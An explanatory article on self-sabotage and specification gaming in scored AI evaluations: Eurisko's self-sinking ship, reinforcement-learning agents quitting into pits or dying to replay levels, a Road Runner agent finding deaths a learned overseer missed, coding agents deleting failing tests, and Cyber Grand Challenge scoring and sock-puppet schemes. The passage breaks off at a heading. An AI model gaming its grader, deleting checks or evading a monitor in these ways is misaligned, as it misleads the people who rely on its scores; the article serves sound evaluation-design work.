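# When self-sabotage scores well in competitive evaluations of AI agents

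## What self-sabotage means in a scored competition

In a contest or test of AI agents, self-sabotage is an action that improves an agent's score by ending, disabling or damaging its own play, assets or working state. An agent is a program, often built on a language model, that takes a series of actions to reach a goal. It may sabotage itself by quitting early, switching off a server it has to keep running, deleting files that count toward its result, or losing a match on purpose. The problem occurs in reinforcement learning, game tournaments, hacking contests and the automatic grading of software work. In all of these settings, the cause is a scoring rule that gives the damaged outcome a higher score than an honest attempt at the task. An early case comes from a war game with imaginary spaceships.

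### Eurisko's fleets

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote a program called Eurisko to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in whatever field he described to it. One of those fields was Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of warships and then sends it against another player's fleet. The publisher, Game Designers Workshop, held a national knockout tournament every July, and Eurisko's fleets won in 1981 and 1982. In *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the project, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%, because he went through its overnight output each morning and weeded out the heuristics he thought were bad.

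Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 big ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model of their rules that such a fleet was optimal. Building one was the intended strategy, meaning the way of earning a high score that they meant to reward. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of them in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own. After four exchanges, the enemy had one ship left against 46. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, agile vessel that no ordinary enemy ship could hit. If a battle went badly, Lenat could leave that vessel alone at the front, pull the other ships back for repairs, and in effect restart the battle as often as he liked. He explained this to his opponent in the final, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

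No ship had harmed itself until the organizers rewrote the rules for 1982. They prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and they slowed down a maneuver in which damaged warships swapped places with intact ones that were serving as fuel tenders in the rear. In the second paper of his series on the nature of heuristics, Lenat wrote that these changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank "so as not to reduce the overall fleet agility". Lenat discussed this ship, which was both attacker and target, under a heuristic that directs attention to cases where one object fills two roles. The same heuristic had earlier produced a fighter that carried itself into battle without a carrier, and the warship that doubled as a tender.

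The story is therefore true, at least as a matter of design, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests on one sentence in a paper about something else. Lenat did not explain there how the tournament calculated fleet agility, or whether any ship sank itself in a tournament battle as opposed to one of Eurisko's simulations. His longer account leaves the trick out, though it does describe a 1982 fleet in which the trick would have made sense: most of the ships were very fast and had no armor at all, so speed was what the fleet had to protect and damage would have come early. (The opponent in the 1982 final resigned without firing a shot.)

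Decades later, players on a Traveller forum tried to work out the missing rule. Pete started a thread there, *Eurisko and TCS*, and asked for the 1982 fleet list, but nobody had it. Another player pointed out that the published rules don't provide for scuttling a ship, so a special tournament rule or a referee's ruling must have allowed it. Pete guessed that the more agile fleet got to choose the range for each round, and that damaged ships destroyed themselves to preserve that choice. He labeled this as speculation.

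As an invented example, suppose a rule sets a fleet's agility to that of its least agile ship. A fleet has fifty ships with agility 6, and a hit reduces one of them to 2. The fleet's agility drops to 2, and sinking the damaged ship brings it back to 6. If the rule used the average instead, the hit would lower the fleet's agility only to 5.92, and hardly anyone would sacrifice a ship to recover 0.08. Both rules count only surviving ships, so removing the worst one raises the fleet's agility. The formula determines how much it rises, and therefore whether the sacrifice is worthwhile.

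Lenat is the only source on how the organizers responded. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, quoted him as saying that they withheld the final 1982 rules until about a week before the tournament, which in the first year would have left Eurisko too little time to settle on a fleet. According to Lenat, after the second win they asked him not to return and told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983. He did not enter. Neither Lenat nor Johnson reports that the organizers objected specifically to the self-sinking ship or wrote a rule against it.

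### Episodes, rewards and flags

Much of the vocabulary for cases like this comes from reinforcement learning, a way of training an agent by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated robot or a computer system, and receives a number called a reward after its actions. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay, so a point now counts for more than a point later.

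An episode can end because time runs out or because the agent reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate or a fall off a cliff. The agent receives no further rewards or penalties after a terminal state, which explains many of the cases in which self-sabotage scores well. Suppose an agent in a maze loses one point per step, a penalty the designer added to encourage speed. Reaching the exit gains 20 points, while falling into a pit beside the starting square loses 5 and ends the episode. An agent that needs 30 steps to get out scores 20 − 30 = −10. An agent that jumps straight into the pit loses one point for the step and 5 for the fall, so it scores −6.

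Outside training, the program or person that turns what an agent did into a score is usually called a grader. It can be a referee with a points table or a suite of automatic tests that runs once the agent has finished. A grader can base the score only on the information it receives. If it runs tests on the files an agent left behind, anything the agent deleted along the way affects the score only as far as the tests depend on it.

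In a hacking contest called capture the flag, or CTF, entrants score by finding and submitting secret strings called flags. The simpler format is a set of separate puzzles, each of which hides a flag behind a weakness such as a badly built website or a breakable cipher. In an attack-defense contest, each team runs the same vulnerable services, attacks the other teams' copies and protects its own. The organizers keep planting new flags in every copy and regularly check that each service is reachable and works correctly. The share of checks that a service passes is its availability. Teams typically gain points for the flags they steal and lose points, or miss out on them, when rivals steal theirs or when a service fails its checks. An entrant in a puzzle contest can sabotage little beyond its own workspace and remaining attempts, but an attack-defense team has running machines that can lose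 it points at any moment, so it has something to gain from switching them off.

### Four forms of self-sabotage

By definition, self-sabotage damages the agent and improves its score. The improvement is best measured against the score the same agent would have got by carrying on with the intended strategy, so it depends on the agent's skill. In the maze above, an agent that knows a ten-step route to the exit earns 10 and has no reason to go near the pit, while an agent that needs 30 steps does better by jumping. The same rule can therefore leave strong entrants unaffected and lead weak ones to sabotage themselves, and a designer who tests it only on strong entrants will miss this.

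The maze agent ends its own play. Resigning, crashing on purpose and running into a terminal state are all this kind of self-sabotage, and they are worthwhile when the agent expects to lose more points by continuing the episode than by ending it.

An agent can also stay in the contest but take its own service offline so that rivals cannot steal flags from it. If the scoring rule deducts fewer points for failed availability checks than for stolen flags, a team that cannot fix a weakness scores better by shutting the service down, even though any real users would lose access to it.

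Eurisko's sinking of its damaged ship is an example of a third form of self-sabotage, destroying state that is scored or used for scoring. The damaged ship lowered the fleet's calculated agility, so sinking it raised that figure. A coding agent does much the same when it deletes a failing test from a project graded on the share of tests that pass. If 18 of 20 tests pass, deleting the two failing tests raises the score from 90 to 100 percent without fixing the software.

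Finally, an agent may lose on purpose for a later or shared gain. A team that has already qualified for the next stage of a tournament may throw its last group match to meet a weaker opponent, or a player may hand a game to a partner who needs the points more. This lowers the score for that match but raises the score the agent is playing for, over the whole tournament or partnership, so anyone who looks at matches one at a time will miss it.

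All four are cases of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of an objective without achieving its purpose. Most specification gaming involves no self-harm. Under the Trillion Credit Squadron rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, enough to keep fighting. Eurisko also scored the value of each of its heuristics, and Johnson reports that Lenat noticed one whose score kept climbing. All it did was look for the most valuable new concepts and enter its own name as their creator. Both tricks exploit a rule without requiring the agent to give anything up, whereas in self-sabotage the agent harms itself and gains more under the rule than it loses.

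### Near neighbors

Doing nothing is the easiest thing to confuse with self-sabotage. An entrant that connects and then takes no action leaves its services running as it found them, while one that goes offline stops services that worked. The two may receive very different scores. Taking no action earns the do-nothing baseline, which can be a surprisingly good score, as it would have been in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous programs.

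Accidental failure usually lowers the score. A chess program that crashes in a winning position forfeits the game, and its developers fix the bug. A sandbagging agent also lowers its score, but it deliberately performs below its ability to be judged less capable, and anything it gains lies outside the contest. A team that throws a group match can look the same to spectators, but it expects to benefit under the tournament's own scoring.

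Harming an opponent is different from self-sabotage. Players in Lenat's game were supposed to sink enemy ships, and entrants in an attack-defense contest are supposed to attack rival services as well as defend their own. Organizers need a conduct rule for attacks that go too far, but they need to change the scoring to address self-sabotage, because the entrant has typically broken no rule.

### Intent is beside the point

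None of these definitions requires an agent to want anything. Eurisko had no notion of cheating. It varied its designs, ran simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each, and kept the designs that won. It found the unhittable ship by accident. In one simulation, the only survivor on one side was a lifeboat that nothing could hit, round after round, so the design went into the fleet. Lenat thought the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players brought ideas from real warfare and Eurisko had few preconceptions. Reinforcement learning can produce self-sabotage in the same way. An agent falls into the pit by accident and gets a higher return than usual, and training makes the fall more frequent. After enough episodes, falling in is a learned behavior, even though neither the agent nor anyone else decided that it should fail.

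A capable language-model agent might also choose self-sabotage after reading the rules and calculating that it scores well. This matters less to the designer than it may seem, because whether self-sabotage scores well depends on the scoring rule and the agent's chances under it, and the designer can work that out before anyone enters. An agent's record of quitting or deleting things is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of any intention to deceive.

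Designers should care because the score stops measuring the skill it is named after. The maze's leaderboard ranks the agent that jumped into the pit above the one that found the exit, so a reader who takes it as a ranking of maze-solving skill gets the order backwards. Lenat wrote that Eurisko had found no fundamental principles of ship design, only unrealistic loopholes and odd interactions among the rules, and that little of it might apply to real navies. That did not bother him, since he had set out to win the tournament. It matters much more to someone who uses a score to decide what an agent can do, because an agent that cannot do the task may get a high score and rank above a capable agent whose attempt lowered its score.

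## Working out when ending an episode early pays

An agent gains by quitting when the value of the terminal state exceeds the expected return from playing on. The value of the terminal state is the reward or penalty for reaching it, plus any rewards or penalties along the way. The expected return from playing on is the average score the agent would get at its current skill level if it kept trying.

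### A worked example

In another maze, the agent loses 1 point for each step. The goal is worth 10 points and lies 20 steps from the start, so walking there scores 10 − 20 = −10. A pit lies 3 steps from the start, and the agent loses 5 points for jumping in, so doing that scores −3 − 5 = −8. That is two points better than reaching the goal, although the designer put the pit there as a hazard.

The designer can raise the penalty for the pit. With a penalty of p, jumping in scores −3 − p, which is worse than the −10 for walking to the goal once p is above 7. The designer can instead raise the reward for the goal. With a reward of w, walking there scores w − 20, which beats the −8 for jumping in once w is above 12. At exactly 7 or 12 the two routes tie, and the agent has no reason to choose the goal. Lowering the penalty for each step also works.

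All of these repairs work only if the agent can find the goal. Suppose the episode stops after 20 steps, and a weaker agent wanders until then without finding anything.

| Rule | Reaches the goal in 20 steps | Wanders for 20 steps | Jumps into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10 | −20 | −8 |
| Pit costs 8 | −10 | −20 | −11 |
| Goal worth 13 | −7 | −20 | −8 |
| Each step costs 0.8 | −6 | −16 | −7.4 |
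| Pit costs 5, plus 1 for each of the 17 unused steps | −10 | −20 | −25 |

With the middle three repairs, the agent that reaches the goal scores higher by continuing, but the wandering agent still scores higher by jumping into the pit. Only the last rule makes it worthwhile for both agents to keep trying. Most real agents are somewhere between the two. One that reaches the goal in half of its runs averages −15. If the penalty for the pit is 8, an agent has to succeed in more than 90% of its runs before continuing scores better than jumping in. A bigger reward for reaching the goal doesn't help an agent that never reaches it, so a designer who expects weak entrants should correct the score for quitting instead.

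The comparison also changes during the episode. Steps already taken lower both scores equally, so only the remaining distances matter. Suppose the time limit is longer and an agent has taken a wrong turn, and is now 2 steps from the pit and 25 from the goal. From there, continuing to the goal scores −15, while entering the pit with a penalty of 8 scores −10. For continuing to score higher in this maze, the penalty has to exceed the distance to the goal, minus the distance to the pit, minus 10. That threshold is 7 at the start and 13 after the wrong turn. The designer should therefore set the penalty high enough for the worst position an agent can get into.

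Discounting also changes the thresholds, because it reduces a distant reward more than a nearby penalty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pit still gives a higher return than the goal (−7.4 compared with −9.1), but the goal has to be worth about 14.5, instead of 12, for reaching it to score better.

An agent may end an episode early by jumping into a pit even when reaching the goal would score higher. In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) described a small grid world for teaching students reinforcement learning. The goal gives a reward of 10 and is eight steps away, the nearest pits are four steps away, and each ordinary step subtracts 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best return from reaching the goal is 6.380, and a pit beats it only if the reward for falling in is above 7.774. When that reward was 5, the trained agent still went into the pit, although that route was worth only about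 4.0. Jueng attributed this to too little exploration. When the reward was 20, the pit was the best choice. Both agents behave the same way, but the first needs more exploration and the second needs different rewards, so it's worth doing the calculation before changing the rules.

### Dying to replay a level

In many games a death doesn't end the episode. The player loses a life and resumes from another position, so the value of that position replaces the terminal state's value.

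*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents trained on Road Runner often learn to get themselves killed. In this Atari game, the player collects birdseed for points while a coyote gives chase. Dying at a precise moment sends the agent back through part of level 1, where it earns more points than it would on level 2. The trick raises the score only while the agent still plays level 2 badly, and that level takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues regard the trick as a local optimum that a human player would never get stuck in. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes the agent as killing itself to avoid losing in level 2, but doesn't mention the extra points.

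Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to lose a life on level 1, this overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions and take over.

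The first Blocker kept deaths low for most of the run, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way to die. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others. Deaths rose to 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight. The team then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight. The game still rewarded any death that got past the Blocker, so the agent's random exploration was in effect a search for deaths the Blocker would miss.

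They also tried a penalty without blocking. In Road Runner, the penalty for a death exceeded the best score their agents had achieved in an episode by 15,000 points, so dying could not benefit an agent. The agents still kept dying, at a rate that didn't appear to be approaching zero. The team investigated why in Pong, where they had made the bottom of the screen off limits. When they switched off learning in an agent that had mastered the game, its forbidden moves fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode, and to zero if it always took its top-rated action. They concluded that continued training kept making the agent forget the penalty, so it had to repeat the mistake to relearn it. Satisfying the inequality removes the incentive to quit, but an agent in training may still quit occasionally.

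*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs that work together to play Nintendo games. The first analyzes a recording of a person playing a game and picks out the memory values that tend to go up. The second tries sequences of button presses in an emulator and chooses those that raise these values further. In Bubble Bobble, where a small dinosaur clears monsters out of caves, the second program wasted its first lives. Murphy explained that the dinosaur reappears so soon after dying that death looks like "a fast way of warping to the corner".

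This is one programmer's reading of his own program's play, in a paper for a joke conference (though he insists that the work is real), and he didn't test it by changing the delay before the dinosaur reappears. The program's play on its last life does fit his reading. Death would now end the game, and the program became careful, even pausing when its prospects looked poor, as it also did in Tetris. In Pac-Man, once the remaining dots were too far away to reach in any of the futures it simulated, staying alive seemed to gain it nothing, and it ran into the ghosts.

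### Adding a constant to every reward

A designer can also create an incentive to quit by accident, with a change that looks harmless. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, the discount factor is g, and the designer adds the same number c to every reward. The return rises by

c + cg + cg² + … + cg^(T−1).

Call this sum S. Multiplying it by g shifts every term along by one place, so S − gS leaves only the first term and the one that falls off the end, which gives S(1 − g) = c(1 − g^T). The added return is therefore

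c(1 − g^T)/(1 − g),

or simply cT when there is no discounting. If c is positive, longer episodes gain more, and if c is negative, they lose more.

In the maze from the worked example, subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which outcome scores better. Suppose steps carry no penalty, the goal scores 10 and the pit scores −5, so the goal is the better choice. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the 20-step route to the goal loses 20 points and the 3-step route to the pit loses 3. The totals are then −10 and −8, which makes the pit the better choice. Adding back as little as 0.12 per step makes the goal better again.

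If every episode has the same length, T is the same for every agent and strategy, so adding c to every reward shifts all returns equally and doesn't change the ranking. The same is true of a task that never ends, where the added return approaches c/(1 − g) whatever the agent does. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the ranking in any task, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes. Some training methods subtract the average reward from every reward to speed up learning. This is harmless in an endless task but can change which strategy is best in an episodic one.

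A positive constant instead makes agents put off finishing. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of answers to textbook exercises, describes an agent that stays in its maze and one that delays winning at tic-tac-toe until the last possible turn. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a boat-racing agent that circled, hitting the same targets, instead of finishing the race. Its designers had not added a constant, but it too could keep earning reward as long as it didn't finish.

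### Death as zero reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves an extreme version of this result. It studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it. AIXI assigns a probability to each thing it might observe next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, the paper interprets the missing 0.1 as the probability of death, meaning that the agent observes nothing further and takes no more actions.

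They compared it with a more familiar definition, in which a dead agent enters a state it can never leave and receives a reward of 0 forever. Every strategy has the same value under both definitions, so death is worth exactly 0 to such an agent, even though nobody specified that value.

Two further theorems concern a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If no reward is ever negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting a reward scale of −1 to 0 up by 1, so that it runs from 0 to 1, turns an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it, because death is the best possible outcome on the first scale and the worst on the second. Designers often treat the two scales as interchangeable.

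The reward for being dead stays at 0 when a constant c is added to all the others, which changes the agent's incentive to end an episode early. A designer can prevent this by including the dead state in the environment and shifting its reward by c too. The shift then adds c(1 − g^T)/(1 − g) before death and cg^T/(1 − g) after it. The sum is c/(1 − g), which doesn't depend on T, so the agent gains nothing from the shift by changing the length of its life.

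Martin and colleagues also showed that AIXI, which learns about its environment as it goes, becomes increasingly confident that it will survive, because it only sees histories in which it survived. They tentatively proposed negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but acknowledged that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. They also cautioned that agents people can actually build may behave differently.

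### Learning what the end is worth

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports the same problem in practical methods for imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In these methods, a second network, the discriminator, gives each step a score D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the step resembles the expert's. A formula turns D into the agent's reward. After the episode ends, the reward is zero by default.

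One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative. The agent can earn reward on every step but gets none after the episode ends, so it may score better by prolonging the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues gave an example with three states, in which the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. Under a well-trained discriminator, the first move earns about 0.3, the second earns about 0.477, and stepping backward earns roughly nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route returns about 0.77. An agent that goes to the second state, steps back, and then follows the expert's route returns about 1.06.

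Another formula, log(D), is never positive, so each step lowers the total reward and the agent scores better by ending the episode early. A third can produce rewards of either sign, but most are negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's. Agents trained with it commonly learned to end episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

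The sign of the reward can matter more than what the discriminator has learned. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output, D, at 0.5 for every step, which made the reward a positive constant. They then trained an agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without ever seeing a demonstration. A constant positive reward favors longer episodes, and this bias happened to help because Hopper's designers want the robot to stay up.

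They fixed this by learning a reward for being finished. They extended each recording with an absorbing state, which follows the end of the episode and leads only to itself, and marked it with a flag that the discriminator could see. Being finished looks like expert behavior and earns a reward if the expert finishes by reaching a target, but having fallen earns little if the expert never falls over. With a reward of a per step in the absorbing state, the end is worth an additional ga/(1 − g). Using this formula directly made training much less stable, so they let the agent learn the value step by step.

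They tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, by imitating people who had done the same tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no repair, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, but with the repair it learned quickly. Someone who writes a scoring rule by hand can get much the same protection by giving each ending its own score, like the pit's score in the last row of the maze table.

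### Shaping rewards at terminal states

A shaping reward is an extra reward that guides an agent toward a distant goal, such as a point for each step in the right direction. The standard safe method assigns every state a number called its potential, Φ. For each move, the agent receives gΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) on top of the ordinary reward. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best strategies unchanged, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem with a condition for tasks that end.

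The condition is necessary because, when an episode ends, no further move subtracts the potential of the last state. Each move adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next move subtracts it. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards therefore add up to g^TΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). The starting potential is the same for every strategy. The other term shrinks to zero in an endless task with discounting, but remains in the agent's total reward when an episode ends.

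Suppose the designer of the maze has raised the pit's penalty to 8, so that the goal scores −10 and the pit −11, and then adds a potential that is 4 at the pit and 0 at the start and the goal. Without discounting, the pit now scores −7, which is again better than the goal. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state prevents this, because the move into the pit then cancels whatever the agent had gained from the potential on the way. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same explanation.

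A drawback of zero potentials is that, when the only ordinary reward is for reaching the goal, every failed attempt gets the same return, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points this out and gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning. That may be a reasonable choice for training, but anyone who makes it has to recheck the quitting inequality for every state in which an episode can stop.

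### Why a time limit is not a true ending

Training runs often cut episodes off after a fixed number of steps to give the agent a fresh start. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that training code should treat such a cutoff differently from a true ending, such as a fall or a checkmate. Many learning methods estimate how good a position is by adding the reward just received to the discounted estimate for the next position. At a true ending there is no next estimate to add, but at a cutoff the task would have continued, so the estimate still belongs in the sum. If the code leaves it out, the agent learns to treat the cutoff as a true ending. When continuing would have brought penalties, being cut off then looks like a way to avoid them.

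Sometimes the time limit is part of the task, as in a contest that lasts ten minutes. The agent then needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues gave the example of an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump on the last step. An agent with no clock can't learn this, and the best it can do is stay put. In another of their examples, each move gives −1, two goals give 50 and 20, and the episode lasts three steps. The agent with a clock stands still when both goals are out of reach. This is an instance of the quitting inequality, since standing still scores 0 and walking scores −3.

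Pardo and colleagues saw the same effect in Hopper. The agent had a limit of 300 steps and received the remaining time as an input. It learned to hop efficiently and then dive forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but ended in a fall. They called this a "photo finish". The dive is good play if the real objective is distance within the limit, but if the designer wanted a robot that keeps hopping, the agent has sabotaged itself because nothing after the limit counts. When they instead treated the limit as an interruption, an agent trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

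*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports the same mistake in a more recent robot-learning method, where an expert can press an emergency stop. When the training code treated a stop as a true ending, the robot learned to avoid stops above all else and its success rate collapsed. This happened even when the added reward was zero throughout, because ending the episode cut off all the rewards that would have followed. The problem was fixed by recording each stop as an interruption and keeping the next position in the calculation. The error made ending the episode too unattractive here, but it would make ending too attractive in a task with mostly negative rewards.

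The length of the limit matters too. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. The limit strongly affected how often an untrained agent reached the goal by chance, and agents that reached it more often early on later performed better. An agent that never reaches the goal has only the step costs to learn from, so any terminal state that stops them will look like an improvement.

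### When a language model decides where to stop

In most of these examples the environment decides when an episode is over. A language model ends its own answer by producing a special end marker, so in training it controls the length of the episode, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out. It can quit at any moment without looking for a pit. (A coding agent has yet another way out if its program can exit before the tests run.)

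Developers often penalize long answers because they use more computing time and memory, and this works like the penalty for each step in the maze. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and every thousand tokens (word fragments) subtracts 0.02. On a hard problem, a model might need 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a 30% chance of being right. Trying would then score 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 on average, while giving up after a hundred tokens would score −0.002. The model would need a success rate of about 40% for an honest attempt to score better than giving up, so training on this rule would teach it to give up on the problems where it most needs practice.

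Some methods covered in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* avoid penalizing every token. DAPO penalizes only answers that exceed a set length, and the penalty grows the further they go over. With that length set at 20,000 tokens, the attempt in the example is worth 0.3 and giving up is worth 0. LEASH strengthens the penalty when answers run longer than a target and relaxes it when they are shorter. With either method, the developer has to choose a length, and if that length is shorter than an honest attempt at the hardest problems, giving up on them may still earn a higher reward than trying.

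## Testing a scoring rule with agents that do nothing

In a maze, a designer can calculate by hand what quitting is worth. This is harder in a contest, because what an entrant gains by playing on depends on its opponents, whose skill the designer doesn't yet know. But the designer can still score a few entrants so simple that their behavior is known in advance. If one of them makes no attempt at the task and still gets a respectable score, some entrants that do try will probably score lower, and they would gain by giving up.

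### The simple entrants

Before the contest, the designer works out from the rules what each of these would score:

- An entrant that does nothing earns the do-nothing baseline, which a weak but honest entrant should be able to beat.
- An entrant that goes offline should not score more than that. If it does, the rule rewards pulling the plug.
- An entrant that only attacks and another that only defends show whether the rule requires both skills or lets a team skip one.
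- An entrant that acts at random shows how much luck and sheer volume can earn.

A mediocre but honest agent, such as one whose patches work but slow its services down, is a useful comparison. Each agent should face passive, average and strong opponents, because a neglected service comes to no harm until an opponent attacks it.

After the contest, the designer can use the logs instead of guesses. They add the same simple entrants to the record, score them on what happened, and check where they would have finished.

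In *House Rules* (2018), Price, Zhivich and colleagues similarly recommend imagining teams that do nothing, only defend, only attack, or play a balanced or randomized strategy. They had designed the scoring for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, the best-documented case in which an entrant that did nothing would have won prize money.

### The product rule

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge to encourage the development of programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. Seven of these programs competed in the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. They had to maintain small network services written for the contest with deliberate vulnerabilities. Each program could submit patched versions of the services, as well as attacks for the organizers to run on its behalf.

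Each service earned a score of

availability × security × evaluation.

In the qualifier, an entrant's total was the sum of its scores over 131 services. In the final, which lasted 96 rounds, it was the sum over all services and rounds. Price and colleagues multiplied the three terms to signal that they mattered equally and that a team could not win by excelling at just one.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 in both events. It was the lower of two figures, one based on the share of functional tests the service passed and the other on its speed and use of memory and disk space. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016), a patch in the final could add 5% to running time and memory use and 20% to file size before the score began to fall, after which it fell more than proportionally.

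The organizers scored security differently in the two events. For the qualifier, they had a known attack, called a reference attack, for every flaw they had planted. If a service stopped none of the reference attacks, its security was 0. Otherwise it was 1 + (R + C)/2, where R was the share of reference attacks the service stopped. C was 1 if it also stopped every attack that entrants had submitted, including its owner's, and 0 if it didn't. The final had no reference attacks. A service's security was 2 in any round in which no rival successfully attacked it, and 1 otherwise.

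The evaluation factor rewarded successful attacks. In the qualifier, it was 2 for an entrant with a working attack on the original service and 1 for everyone else. In the final, it was 1 + x/6, where x was the number of the six opponents the attack worked against. An entrant that successfully attacked two opponents and kept its own copy safe and fully available scored 1 × 2 × 1.33, or about 2.67.

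The following table shows what the simple entrants earn per service, or per service per round in the final. The defender's patches are perfect, and the columns for the final leave out the round in which a patch is being installed.

| Entrant | Qualifier, first draft | Qualifier, as held | Final, no rival has a working attack | Final, a rival has one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
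| Goes offline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only attacks | 2 | 0 | up to 4 | up to 2 |
| Only defends | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks and defends | 4 | 4 | up to 4 | up to 4 |

An agent that goes offline scores 0 throughout because its score is multiplied by its availability, which is 0. The organizers anticipated this strategy. The official brochure, Cyber Grand Challenge's *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, points out that defending software would be easy if a player could just disable all its functionality. A contest that awards separate points for uptime needs its own check.

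In the qualifier, an agent that did nothing handed back the original program. That program stopped none of the reference attacks, so its security score and its total were both 0. In the final, the security score stayed at 2 until a rival broke in, and it could not fall below 1. A team that left a service unchanged therefore earned at least a quarter of the maximum score for it, and half if no rival broke in.

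The qualifier nearly had the same weakness. In the first draft of its rules, which DARPA opened to public comment until February 2014, the security formula was 1 + (R + C)/2, even for a service that stopped no attacks. An entrant that returned all 131 services unchanged would have scored at least 131 out of a possible 524. The version released that March set security to zero for such a service. Price and colleagues list this among the changes they made after considering strategies that would score well without advancing the field. The draft formula for the final also gave an untouched service 1 or 2, and that formula was kept.

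Price and colleagues report scores for simple entrants in the final, but they calculate them for a two-team game in which the other team does nothing. An entrant that only defends then scores 2, the same as one that does nothing, because defending gains no points against a passive opponent. An entrant that only attacks scores 4, the same as the balanced one. How much defending helps in a real contest depends on how often rivals find working attacks, which everybody misjudged.

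### Sock-puppet teams in the qualifier

The organizers also modeled entrants that would lose on purpose. The qualifier was online and open to many teams, so a cheater could have registered extra teams, known as sock puppets, to help a main team. DARPA describes several such attacks, all against the competition rules, and explains which scoring features were meant to stop them.

In one scheme, the sock puppets sabotage themselves to help the main team. They put secret flaws into their own replacement programs and tell the main team how to trigger them, so the main team gets credit for breaking in without finding a real vulnerability. The scoring prevented this by giving attackers credit only for attacks that worked on the original service, and none for breaking replacement programs.

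In another scheme, the sock puppets submit genuine attacks that all contain an agreed marker, and the main team's patch blocks any input containing it. If the security score had depended on the number of attacks a service withstood, a few hundred of these would have given a worthless patch a high score. Under the adopted rule, withstanding all the submitted attacks added at most half a point to security, however many there were, and only if the patch also stopped at least one reference attack.

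A competitor asked why DARPA didn't add the entrants' own attacks to the reference set, since some services had real flaws that the reference attacks missed. The answer was that a team's sock puppets could then fill the set with attacks on flaws the team had already patched. So the qualifier sometimes gave a good patch too little credit, but this made it harder for a cheat to inflate the score.

Several finalists later planted flaws in their own patches to protect themselves. Opponents could download every patch, and Price and colleagues learned in interviews that some teams had added a back door in case a rival reused their patches. Another team included an obvious flaw that attackers could not reach on the contest's hardware, and several opponents wasted attacks on it.

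### Rescoring the final

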